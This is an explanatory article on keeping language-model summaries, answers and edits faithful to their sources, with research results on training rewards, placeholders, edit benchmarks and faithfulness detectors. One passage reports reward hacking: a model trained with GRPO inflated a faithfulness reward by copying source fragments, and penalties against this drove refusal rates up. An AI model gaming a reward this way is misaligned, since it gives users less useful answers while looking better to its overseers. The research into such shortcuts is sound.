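| Test | Original model | Context-DPO | CANOE |
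|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on altered passages (ConFiQA) | 58.2 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions on altered passages (FaithEval) | 52.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| Questions with retrieved documents (FollowRAG) | 44.8 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 64.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 |
| Text simplification (WikiLarge) | 77.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
| Long answers (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 |

Context-DPO improved performance on the task used in training but barely improved summaries and long answers. It lowered performance on multiple-choice questions, and Qwen-2.5 7B showed a similar fall, from 56.1 to 45.7 percent. A model can evidently learn to follow altered facts in one format without learning to follow sources in general.

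### Training with rewards

CANOE uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model generates several answers to each question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Si and colleagues used 10,000 short questions with passages that GPT-4o had written from facts in Wikidata. Some passages state the answer directly, some require several steps of reasoning, and some mix in unrelated material or contradict common knowledge.

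A program can easily check a short answer such as "Japan", but not a paragraph. CANOE therefore has the model write a full answer followed by a short one. To score the full answer, the program puts it in place of the source and asks the model the question again. The full answer earns a reward if the model then gives the correct short answer.

The method transferred better than Context-DPO, though Llama-3 8B mostly gained more on altered passages, which resemble the training questions, than on summaries and long answers. The reward for full answers is also a weak test of faithfulness, because the model could still pick out the right fact from an answer that also contained an invented sentence. When Si and colleagues applied GRPO to the short answers alone, the model began copying fragments of the source even when asked for a full answer, and its writing quality scored 23.5, compared with 79.7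 under the complete method.

Copying is a wider problem for rewards based on faithfulness. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, examined a common reward, the share of sentences in an answer that a detector judges the source to support. They treated a sentence as copied if at least half its words belonged to exact matches of five or more words. In a set of responses with human labels, 1.9 percent of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2 percent of sentences that models had written themselves. The expected reward is:

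reward = own support rate + copied share × (copied support rate − own support rate)

According to those human labels, 98.1 percent of copied sentences are supported, compared with 87.8 percent of the sentences the model writes itself. At these rates, a model that copies 30 percent of its sentences would score 90.9 percent. If it copied 70 percent, it would score 95.0 percent without getting any better at writing its own.

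Qwen3.5-9B learned this shortcut when Pham and colleagues trained it on the reward with GRPO. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 percent, but the copied share of the text also rose, from 38.8 to 72.8 percent. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected answers it contained fell from 45.5 to 27.6 percent. Penalising movement away from the original model kept copying level but raised refusals from 6.1 to 14.7 percent. A direct penalty on copying led the model to decline 64.5 percent of questions, and many of the sentences it did write only repeated what the question implied.

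The solution rewards only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question, and that the detector classifies as supported by the source. It also compares sentences with one another, because ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer that answer's reward. Across four models and five question sets, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38 percent and increased the number of supported ones by 46 percent.

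The improvement transferred to new questions. The median reduction in errors was 38 percent on the three collections not used in training, compared with 32 percent on the two that were. Human annotators confirmed the improvement on 250 questions, finding 24.8 percent of one trained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2 percent for the original model. All five collections involved answering questions, so the gains may not extend to summaries or edits. The largest model had 9 billion parameters. When the passages did not contain an answer, the trained models declined to answer less often, and in those cases an LLM judge preferred the original model's refusal.

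A different reward avoids the detector and brings the comparison behind context-aware decoding into training. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, measure how much the probability of an answer falls when they remove its most important supporting document:

contribution = log *p*(answer with all documents) − log *p*(answer without the key document)

They divide this by the square root of the answer's length, so that long answers don't get high rewards just for having more tokens, and give no reward if the contribution is too small. With the Mill Bridge probabilities and natural logarithms, the contribution is log(0.45 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.2, for 1932 and −0.5 for 1934, so 1934 gets no reward. On a test designed to separate document use from stored knowledge, models trained with this reward scored more than 3 points higher than comparable models.

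Tan and colleagues found that the reward consistently favoured tokens taken from the documents, so it may also encourage copying. It can also lead the model to give what they call "faithfully wrong" answers, which repeat an error in the source. To prevent these, they keep the reward only if the answer matches a known correct answer, and otherwise set it to zero. If the answer key gave the bridge's real opening year, a faithful answer of 1932 would get no reward. This makes sense for a system that answers factual questions, but it no longer trains the model to report what a source says when the source is wrong.

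### Exact quotation and placeholders

Training makes faithful wording more likely but can't guarantee it. Software can guarantee that particular words or figures match the source. For example, a developer can number the sentences in the source and have the model return only sentence numbers, which a program then replaces with the sentences themselves. Alternatively, the model can write out a quotation, and a program can reject it unless those exact words appear in the source.

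*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, a method for writing text from tables and other structured data. The model writes text with field names in place of values. It might write "Mill Bridge carries *daily_vehicles* vehicles a day", and a program would replace the field name with 8,000. The reader can hover over the number to see which field it came from. In a variant, the model first writes ordinary text and then rewrites it with field names, which takes about twice as many tokens.

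SymGen's effect on quality depended on the model and the task. GPT-4's short biographies matched human-written references slightly better with SymGen than without it, while its basketball reports matched them slightly worse. On 32 financial questions, with no examples in the prompt, SymGen lowered GPT-3.5's rate of acceptable answers from 93.75 to 65.63 percent and GPT-4's from 93.75 to 87.5 percent. In up to 4 percent of outputs in the writing tests, the model named a field that the program could not fill.

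A program can copy a value correctly into a sentence where it doesn't belong. Suppose the bridge data contain the fields *year_opened*, with the value 1932, and *year_repaired*, with the value 1951. If the model writes "Mill Bridge opened in *year_repaired*", the program will produce "Mill Bridge opened in 1951". The claim is unsupported because the model chose the wrong field. The program checks that the field exists and copies its value, but it doesn't check whether the value fits the sentence. Even when the model chooses the right field, the words around the value can be unsupported, as in "Traffic has fallen to 8,000 vehicles a day" when the data contain no earlier figure.

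Such misplacements were rare in the basketball reports. Three of the researchers checked the references in reports on 20 games and judged 99.8 percent of GPT-3.5's and 99.5 percent of GPT-4's correct in context. A program that searched the text for matching values scored only 35 and 46 percent, because many fields contained the same number. Even so, if reports had 40 references each, and every reference had an independent 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, about 18 percent of reports would contain at least one misplaced value.

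The researchers also tested whether the links helped people find such errors. They took correct basketball reports and replaced one reference with another whose value differed from the original by no more than 2, so each planted error was a real value from the wrong field. Sixty participants each read four reports, two of them with links, and decided whether each report contained an error. With links, they took 20 percent less time on average and felt 5 percent more confident, but they were no more likely to judge correctly.

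The risk is greater when readers take a link as proof that a statement is right. Zewe (2024), in *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses*, notes that a human checker might miss a reference to the wrong variable. A checker might also miss an exact quotation applied to the wrong thing. The Mill Bridge memo uses "probably superficial" to describe cracks in a pier, so a summary that applied those words to damage on the road surface would misreport the memo.

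### Choosing a method

Placeholders are usually the best choice when the source is a table, because a program can copy every number exactly and show where it came from. Software should also calculate any totals or differences the text needs. A person or a separate checker still has to check that the field names match the sentence and that the table supports words such as "fell" or "because".

Software should quote a legal clause exactly, because small changes in wording can change an obligation. It should return the whole clause, along with any exceptions and definitions the clause depends on. If the reader needs an explanation, it can go in a separate paragraph under the quotation. Context-aware decoding is less suitable for the clause itself, because it makes the right words more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

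Exact copying is too restrictive for most news summaries, which have to combine and shorten material from several paragraphs. The better choice is a model trained to follow sources, with an instruction that lets it give corrections separately. A developer who can read the token probabilities might add context-aware decoding, preferably with an adjustable strength, because the article and the model's stored knowledge will agree on many points. Quotations are still useful for disputed statements. Even after CANOE training, about a quarter of Llama-3 8B's news summaries contained something the detector flagged as unsupported, so summaries produced with these methods still need checking.

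Free-form answers leave the model the most choice, since it must decide which documents matter, what follows from them and whether they answer the question. Training can help, but a developer should measure refusals and the amount of useful content as well as the share of supported sentences. The prompt should allow the model to decline or give a partial answer. If the user also wants the model's stored knowledge, the answer should keep it separate from what the documents support, and the developer can filter the claims after generation.

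## Editing and rewriting without changing the meaning

An edit usually has to keep everything in its source, whereas a summary can leave most of it out. When a model corrects a draft or rearranges a working document, the draft and the new version should therefore entail each other. The model has added or changed something if the draft doesn't entail the new version, and it has lost something if the new version doesn't entail the draft.

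An editor of the Mill Bridge memo could change "probably superficial" to "probably only on the surface" without changing the meaning. "The pier has cracks" follows from the memo but omits the engineer's assessment, while "the cracks are superficial" overstates it. An edit that preserves every claim can still disappoint a writer who cares about tone and emphasis or wants the text to sound like their own.

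### An experiment with essays

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. In the second group, 28 people generated little or none of their text with the model, and the researchers treated the other 27 as heavy users. An LLM judge labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

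The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people without the model. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 20 to about 34 percent would produce it. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. Light users, who mostly asked for information or advice, gave ratings similar to those of people without the model.

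The researchers randomly assigned who could use the model, but the participants chose how much to use it. People who hand an essay to a model may have weaker opinions on the topic or less interest in the task, and either could lead to more neutral essays even if the model distorted nothing. Before the task, the researchers asked about AI and writing habits but not about money and happiness, so they couldn't compare each essay with its writer's initial opinion.

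### Eighty-six drafts and their revisions

The second part of the study is closer to ordinary editing because it starts from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku so they could compare each model's revision with the writer's own.

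They used five instructions:

- revise the essay
- rewrite it at a similar length
- revise it for grammar
- treat it as a first paragraph and finish the essay
- expand on its ideas

The last two require new content, so the user is requesting a large change. The researchers call the rewriting instruction "minimal", but its wording doesn't require the model to leave anything unchanged. Only the grammar instruction tests whether a model can correct a text and otherwise preserve it.

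Claude Haiku failed that test on one essay. The student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which nearly reverses it and supports adopting the cars, although the edited passage still opposes adopting them now. The edit also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models often changed conclusions even in light edits, but they give only examples, not a count.

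The main measurements cover whole essays. The students replaced few words when revising their own work, and most of their revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3 on a measure of how far the mix of words had moved from the first draft. The models' "minimal" rewrites averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. Those rewrites also had 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns and 40 to 87 percent more adjectives. The models made the essays more formal and less personal, which fits the heavy users' complaint about voice but doesn't show that the arguments changed.

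### Distance between embeddings

The researchers measured changes in meaning with sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar subjects and wording tend to get similar lists. The researchers reduced each list to two numbers, plotted every essay as a point and drew an arrow from the first draft to the revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were mostly longer and pointed the same way, into an area that contained none of the human essays.

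This is good evidence that the models made different people's essays more alike, but weaker evidence about meaning, because embeddings also respond to style. Rewriting a chatty paragraph in formal English can move its embedding a long way without changing a claim. Adding "not" to "the bridge is safe" reverses the claim but may barely move the embedding, since almost every word is the same. An editor therefore has reason to look for changes when an arrow is long, but a short arrow doesn't show that the meaning has survived.

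In one analysis, the grammar edits also moved the essays further when the prompt included the expert's comments. GPT-5 mini's edits moved them by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.033 and 0.012. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so they gave the models a reason to change more than the grammar. A prompt for a grammar check alone is better without such comments.

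### Testing an edit by reversing it

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, test edits without asking anyone to write a correct answer. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs each edit with an instruction that should undo it. One test uses the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model first splits the ledger into separate files, one for each expense category. In a new session, where it can't see the original, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original.

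The benchmark contains 310 sets of documents and edits from 52 fields of work, including recipes, subtitles, crystallography and sheet music. The documents are real, and most are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each set has 5 to 10 pairs of edits, along with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the model doesn't need. A full run chains ten round trips, or 20 edits. Each round trip starts from the document the previous one produced, and nobody corrects the document during the run.

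For each field, the researchers wrote a parser, a program that breaks the document into its meaningful parts and compares them with the original. The recipe parser bases 40 percent of the score on the ingredients, 40 percent on the steps and 20 percent on the tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score. The table gives the average scores for all 19 models, where 100 means that the document came back intact.

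| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
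| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| o3 | 85.2 | 58.1 | 48.2 |
| o1 | 86.4 | 57.6 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.3 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.1 | 25.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

Each parser weighs the parts of a document differently, so a score of 80.9 doesn't mean that 80.9 percent of the words were preserved. A short test can be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits, but Kimi finished nearly 16 points ahead.

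Laban and colleagues also used the parsers to check easier ways of comparing two versions of a document. They compared other measures with the parser scores on pairs of similar length, so that a missing section wouldn't give the answer away. On a scale where 1 means that two measures rank the pairs identically, agreement with the parser scores was about 0.40 for an embedding model and 0.47 for GPT-5.4 as a judge. Both tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked like the originals.

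### Gradual or sudden loss

If Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost the same fraction of the document at every step, the loss per step would follow from its final score:

1 − 0.809<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.0105

That is about 1 percent per edit, which a user might accept. The equivalent figures are about 1.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.4.

The losses were mostly sudden. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a single round trip that lost at least 10 points. These failures caused 81 to 97 percent of each model's total loss. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38.1 percent of runs contained at least one. Across all runs, Gemini lost an average of 19.2 points to critical failures and 3.0 to smaller errors. This suggests that an affected run lost about 50 points to critical failures (19.2 / 0.381), while a typical unaffected run lost very little.

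When losses are sudden, a user may see several perfect edits, stop checking and then miss the one that ruins the document. If every edit instead caused a 1 percent loss, checking any one of them would give a fair idea of the rest.

Weaker models mostly deleted material. Deletion accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for the two Claude models, where the rest came from content that was still present but wrong. Wrong content, such as altered amounts in a ledger, is harder for a user to spot than a missing page because the document's length doesn't reveal it.

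Losses slowed as runs went on, partly because most document sets had fewer than ten pairs of edits and the runs had to repeat some. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated one pair of edits ten times, but at 66.9 when it used different pairs. Even with repetition, GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7 when the researchers extended the runs to 100 edits, and it was still losing content.

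### Tools, length and type of document

Four GPT models did worse at editing when Laban and colleagues gave them basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. After 20 edits, they scored an average of 6 points lower with the tools than without them. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with the tools and 71.5 without. A program can change one line and leave the rest untouched, but the models often used the tools to write out whole files again, which risked changing text that should have stayed the same. They also had to process two to five times as much input.

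This result has a narrow scope because the researchers tested tools they describe as basic, and they say a better system might do more. They also left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools should help most. The test therefore gives little reason to avoid search-and-replace for a small correction.

Scores fell further on longer documents. In a test with five kinds of document and no irrelevant material, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. In the main test, removing the irrelevant material raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

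Python code was the exception to the general decline. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python was the only field in which most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields. The researchers link the Python result to training, since developers can check code automatically and reward a model for getting it right. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.2's losses were smaller on repetitive, structured documents than on ordinary prose. A model that edits code reliably may therefore be less reliable when it edits a report.

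### What a round trip can't test

A perfect round trip shows that information survived, but not that the model made the requested edit well. A half-sorted ledger, for example, may be easier to restore than a fully sorted one. To see how often models left edits incomplete, Laban and colleagues had an LLM judge classify 12,409 individual edits. The models at least partly attempted 93.8 percent of them, so few high scores came from doing nothing. But they carried out 16.7 percent only in part, which may have inflated some scores. The method also can't show whether an error came from the edit or from the attempt to undo it.

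The larger limitation is that many edits have no exact inverse. Nobody can write an instruction that turns a polished paragraph back into the clumsy one it came from. DELEGATE-52 therefore excludes requests such as "improve the writing style", which many people make of a model and which Abdulhai and colleagues studied. Its edits are also demanding, often reorganising a whole document, so its scores don't predict how often a model will damage a letter while correcting its spelling.

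The results will also soon be out of date. The tested version of GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, and it scored 71.5 after 20 edits, compared with 14.7 for GPT-4o. The newest models in the test are from early 2026, so their successors may do considerably better. Users can check this by running a few round trips on their own documents.

### Copies of copies

Laban and colleagues borrowed the round trip from machine translation, where researchers translate a text into another language and back, then compare the result with the original. Repeated paraphrasing has no such reverse step. Each version becomes the source for the next, and a version can be faithful to the one before it without being faithful to the original.

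Gradual changes in meaning are easy to miss because entailment is looser than logical proof. "The cracks are probably superficial" might become "the cracks appear to be minor", then "the cracks are minor", then "Mill Bridge has minor damage". A reader who saw only two neighbouring versions might accept each small change, but the engineer never ruled out serious damage elsewhere on the bridge. If each rewrite independently had a 97 percent chance of keeping a particular qualification, the qualification would survive ten rewrites only about 74 percent of the time.

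Summaries of research are especially prone to this kind of drift because a study's findings depend on details that look unnecessary. The essay experiment found that participants who chose to rely heavily on GPT-4o mini wrote neutral essays more often than participants without it. An editor could shorten this to "people who rely on AI write more neutral essays". The change to the present tense makes a result about one group, one model and one question read like a general rule. A further edit might produce "AI makes people's writing more neutral", which turns an association into a cause. The paper's own abstract partly makes the same change by stating that heavy use "led to" the increase.

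The title *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* likewise states the result of a simulation as a general rule. After the paper attracted attention, its researchers published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026) to clarify what it does and doesn't claim. They describe the work as a controlled evaluation and part of an effort to understand why strong benchmark results don't always carry over to real tasks.

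Anyone editing a summary of research should keep the words that limit a finding. These include the group studied, the conditions, the past tense, hedges such as "may", and verbs that distinguish a cause from an association. The editor should also check the original study, since the summary may already have lost some of them.

### A procedure for editing

Neither study tested a complete procedure for safe editing, but their results support several precautions.

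A user should send the model the section that needs work, without unrelated documents, and ask for one kind of change at a time. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, tasks that involved one kind of operation averaged 94.0, compared with 82.6 for tasks that combined five. Splitting, merging and classifying material caused more trouble than local changes to the text. The user should also specify what must stay the same. "Correct spelling and grammar, and leave every other word as it is" sets a clearer limit than "revise this essay for grammar".

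For light corrections, the writer can ask the model for a list of changes instead of a new draft. Each item gives the exact words to replace and the proposed replacement. The writer accepts or rejects each one, and ordinary software makes the accepted changes, so the model can't change a sentence that isn't on the list.

After every step, the user should compare the new version with the previous one in a file-comparison program, which marks every word that differs. In the self-driving car essay, it would have marked the change from "perks" to "drawbacks" and the loss of "perhaps". The user should keep each version and return to the last good one when something goes wrong, because asking the model to repair a damaged document adds another edit. The user should also compare the final version with the original to catch gradual drift that the step-by-step comparisons can miss.

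When a model has rewritten a whole paragraph, a word-by-word comparison marks almost every word and becomes hard to use, so the reader has to compare claims instead. The new paragraph should keep every claim in the old one and add none that doesn't follow from it. An automatic detector can help but needs to run in both directions. For a ledger or table, a short program can compare the number of entries and the totals before and after. These checks won't catch two swapped amounts, so the program should also match individual entries where it can.

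Placeholders can protect passages that must not change, such as quotations, legal clauses, names and figures from a table. The program that fills them in should confirm that each placeholder appears the right number of times. If the model needs to read a passage to edit the text around it, the user can leave the passage visible and have the program reject any version that changes its wording. A person still has to read the surrounding sentences, because a model could leave "probably superficial" untouched and write "The engineer wrongly described the cracks as" in front of it.

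Some sentences, such as the engineer's ambiguous one about the festival, can't be edited safely until the writer clarifies them. The instruction should require the model to leave such a sentence unchanged and list its possible readings in a question to the writer.

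## Checking a text against its source

A model's summary or edit has to be compared with its source. A person, software or both can do this, and the steps are the same. Suppose a model summarises the Mill Bridge memo like this: "Mill Bridge opened in 1932. It carries 8,000 vehicles a day, and its cracks are superficial."

1. Split the output into claims. This summary makes three, about the opening date, the traffic and the cracks.
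2. Restore the context that each claim lost in the split. "It carries 8,000 vehicles a day" becomes "Mill Bridge carries 8,000 vehicles a day".
3. Find the relevant passage in the source. For the cracks, this is the whole sentence "The cracks are probably superficial, but nobody has yet inspected the base of the pier."
4. Judge whether the passage entails the claim. The memo supports the date and the traffic figure, but not the claim about the cracks, which drops "probably".
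5. Combine the verdicts. Under a strict rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. A proportional score gives it two out of three, or 67 percent.
6. Look separately for omissions. The summary doesn't mention that nobody has inspected the base of the pier, and checking its three claims would never reveal this.

Mistakes in the early steps affect the verdict. If the checker restores the context wrongly and writes "the cracks in the road surface", it will test a claim that is not in the summary. If it finds only half of the relevant sentence, it may miss a condition. The rule for combining verdicts also matters when comparing published results, because a summary with 19 supported claims and one invented claim scores 95 percent on the proportional measure and fails on the strict one.

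### How the split changes the score

Models that split a text into claims differ in how finely they divide it. Suppose one model splits an article into 14 claims and another splits it into 22, and each list contains two unsupported claims. The article scores 85.7 percent with the shorter list and 90.9 percent with the longer one. The eight extra claims may be trivial ones, such as "Mill Bridge is a bridge", which raise the score without making the article more faithful.

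A finer split can have the opposite effect under the strict rule, because every extra claim is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects 2 percent of supported claims, and these errors are independent, it will reject a fully supported article about 25 percent of the time if the article is split into 14 claims and 36 percent of the time if it is split into 22. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same splitter and instructions for both.

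### Entailment models and question-answering checks

Early automatic checkers reused entailment models, which researchers had trained on pairs of short texts to predict whether one follows from the other. Few large collections of hand-labelled summaries existed, so it was hard to train a checker directly. SummaC, a method from 2022, paired each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the document, scored every pair for entailment and combined the scores.

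Checking a claim against one source sentence at a time works poorly when the support is spread over several sentences. If one sentence gives George Harrison's birth date and another gives the release date of his album, neither alone entails that he was 25 when it came out. A checker that reads longer passages can combine the two, but it also has to process more irrelevant text.

QAGS, a question-answering check from 2020, generates questions from a summary, answers them from the summary and again from the document, and compares the answers. For the Mill Bridge summary, it might generate the question "When did Mill Bridge open?" and get 1932 both times. It doesn't check claims that none of its questions cover. Its result also depends on how strictly the program compares answers. A loose comparison would accept "superficial" and "probably superficial" as the same because they share a word.

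### Trained detectors and LLM judges

More recent detectors are trained on the task itself. AlignScore, with 355 million parameters, was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven existing tasks. MiniCheck was trained on artificial examples of unsupported claims, which a large language model wrote because real labelled ones were scarce. Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, has released one version of its Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), with 110 million parameters, but keeps most details of its training confidential.

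An LLM judge needs no special training, so it is easy to set up, but it usually costs more to run than a small detector.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared these methods on four collections of human-labelled summaries. AggreFact contains output from older summarisation systems, RAGTruth and TofuEval contain output from early large language models, and FaithBench (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains deliberately hard cases. Both teams included Vectara employees.

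The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of unfaithful summaries that a method flags and the percentage of faithful ones that it passes. A method that guesses at random, or gives every summary the same verdict, scores 50. In every column except the last, methods check each summary as a whole.

| Method | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average | Average, claim by claim |
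|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (355 million parameters) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| MiniCheck (355 million) | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 | 72.1 |

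Splitting the summaries into claims helped the three small detectors and hurt the larger MiniCheck and both judges. A small model probably benefits from checking one claim at a time, whereas a larger model can already follow a whole summary and loses context when the summary is split. The judges also used different prompts in the two conditions, so splitting may not explain all of their decline.

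Newer detectors do better, at least on easier material. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that gives a short explanation with each verdict. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for claims with known labels. They discarded an example if its verdict was wrong, if its explanation didn't make a smaller model more confident in the right verdict, or if it helped with too few other kinds of case. They trained Llama-3.1 8B on the rest, then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts and explanations that led a copy of Llama without this training to the correct verdict.

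The FaithLens paper tests its model on twelve collections, which don't include FaithBench. It reports macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and averages the result over faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithLens averaged 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 as a judge, 80.7 for MiniCheck, 76.1 for GPT-4o and 56.3 for Llama before training. Checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

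The useful result is that FaithLens matched GPT-5.2 at a small fraction of the cost, since a lead of 0.3 points means little. An earlier review of the same test collections found 6.6 percent of the examples mislabelled and another 9.1 percent ambiguous. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version, but cleaning is unlikely to make labels accurate to within a fraction of a point. The training rewarded explanations that led another model to the right verdict, but such an explanation can be convincing without describing how FaithLens reached its own verdict.

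In tests on ten of the detectors and judges, including FaithLens, neither splitting claims further nor restoring their context changed any average by more than about half a point. The test items were already individual claims, so there was little for either step to fix. Splitting seems worthwhile when a small detector checks a long output, but not when a strong judge checks a single sentence.

### Hard cases and borderline grades

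To build FaithBench, Bao and colleagues collected passages that ten language models had summarised and ran five detectors on the summaries. They kept the passages whose summaries the detectors disagreed about most, reasoning that software can already catch obvious errors. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the field, then marked the unsupported parts of each summary. The preprint covers 660 summaries of 66 passages, and the later version covers 750 summaries of 75 passages.

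The annotators used three grades for text that departed from the passage. "Unwanted" covers claims that contradict the passage, or that are neither supported by it nor true. "Benign" covers additions that a reader would accept because common knowledge or reasoning supports them. "Questionable" covers cases where people disagree about whether the text departs from the passage. In a summary of the Mill Bridge memo, "cracks in one of the piers that hold up the bridge" would be benign, because piers hold up bridges. "The engineer isn't worried about the cracks" would be questionable, since some readers would infer it from "probably superficial" and others wouldn't.

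A model's rank depends on which of these grades count against it. When only unwanted text counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten, with unwanted text in 49 percent of its summaries. Its rate rose to 84 percent when all three grades counted, and it fell to joint seventh. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo swapped places at the top.

Annotators found the borderline grades hard to apply. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts. It was 0.75 for summaries graded either consistent or unwanted, but fell to 0.58 when questionable was added as a third category and benign text was counted as consistent. Both figures measure agreement after discussion. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

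The preprint counted questionable summaries as unfaithful and benign ones as faithful. The detectors' balanced accuracy ranged from 45 to 58 percent, so most did little better than chance. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose passages whose summaries detectors disagreed on. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, at most three of them can be right, so a collection full of such summaries will produce low scores. But GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck took no part in the selection and still scored only 58 and 55 percent at best. These summaries therefore seem to be hard for detectors in general, though the scores don't show how a detector would perform on ordinary summaries.

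### Showing the judge labelled examples

Annotators' grades can also help an LLM judge. Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article, along with the annotators' marks, grades and references to the source. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the judge received nine labelled summaries before grading the tenth.

With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the best prompt without examples. GPT-4o reached 79.5 percent, and even a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 71.9 percent. These figures exclude benign and questionable summaries. Adding more examples mainly helped the judge catch errors it had missed, but also slightly increased false alarms. A majority vote of several judges, including o3-mini, did no better than o3-mini alone.

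FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the annotators' ranking than that of Vectara's leaderboard, which used HHEM. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order to the annotators, and the leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order.

To get this gain, someone must first label several summaries of the same article. Different models often make similar mistakes about one article, so the labelled examples can help the judge find the passages that models get wrong. This suits a benchmark that tests many models on the same texts, but it doesn't help with a new document unless someone first labels a few summaries of it. FaithJudge also remained unreliable on borderline text. It passed 50 of the 84 summaries that annotators had graded benign and flagged the other 34.

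### Errors in the human labels

All these accuracy figures treat the human labels as correct, but *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) gives a reason to doubt those labels. Most definitions of faithfulness apply the strict rule, but many collections contain only one human label for each whole summary. An annotator who finds nearly all of a long summary accurate may label it faithful.

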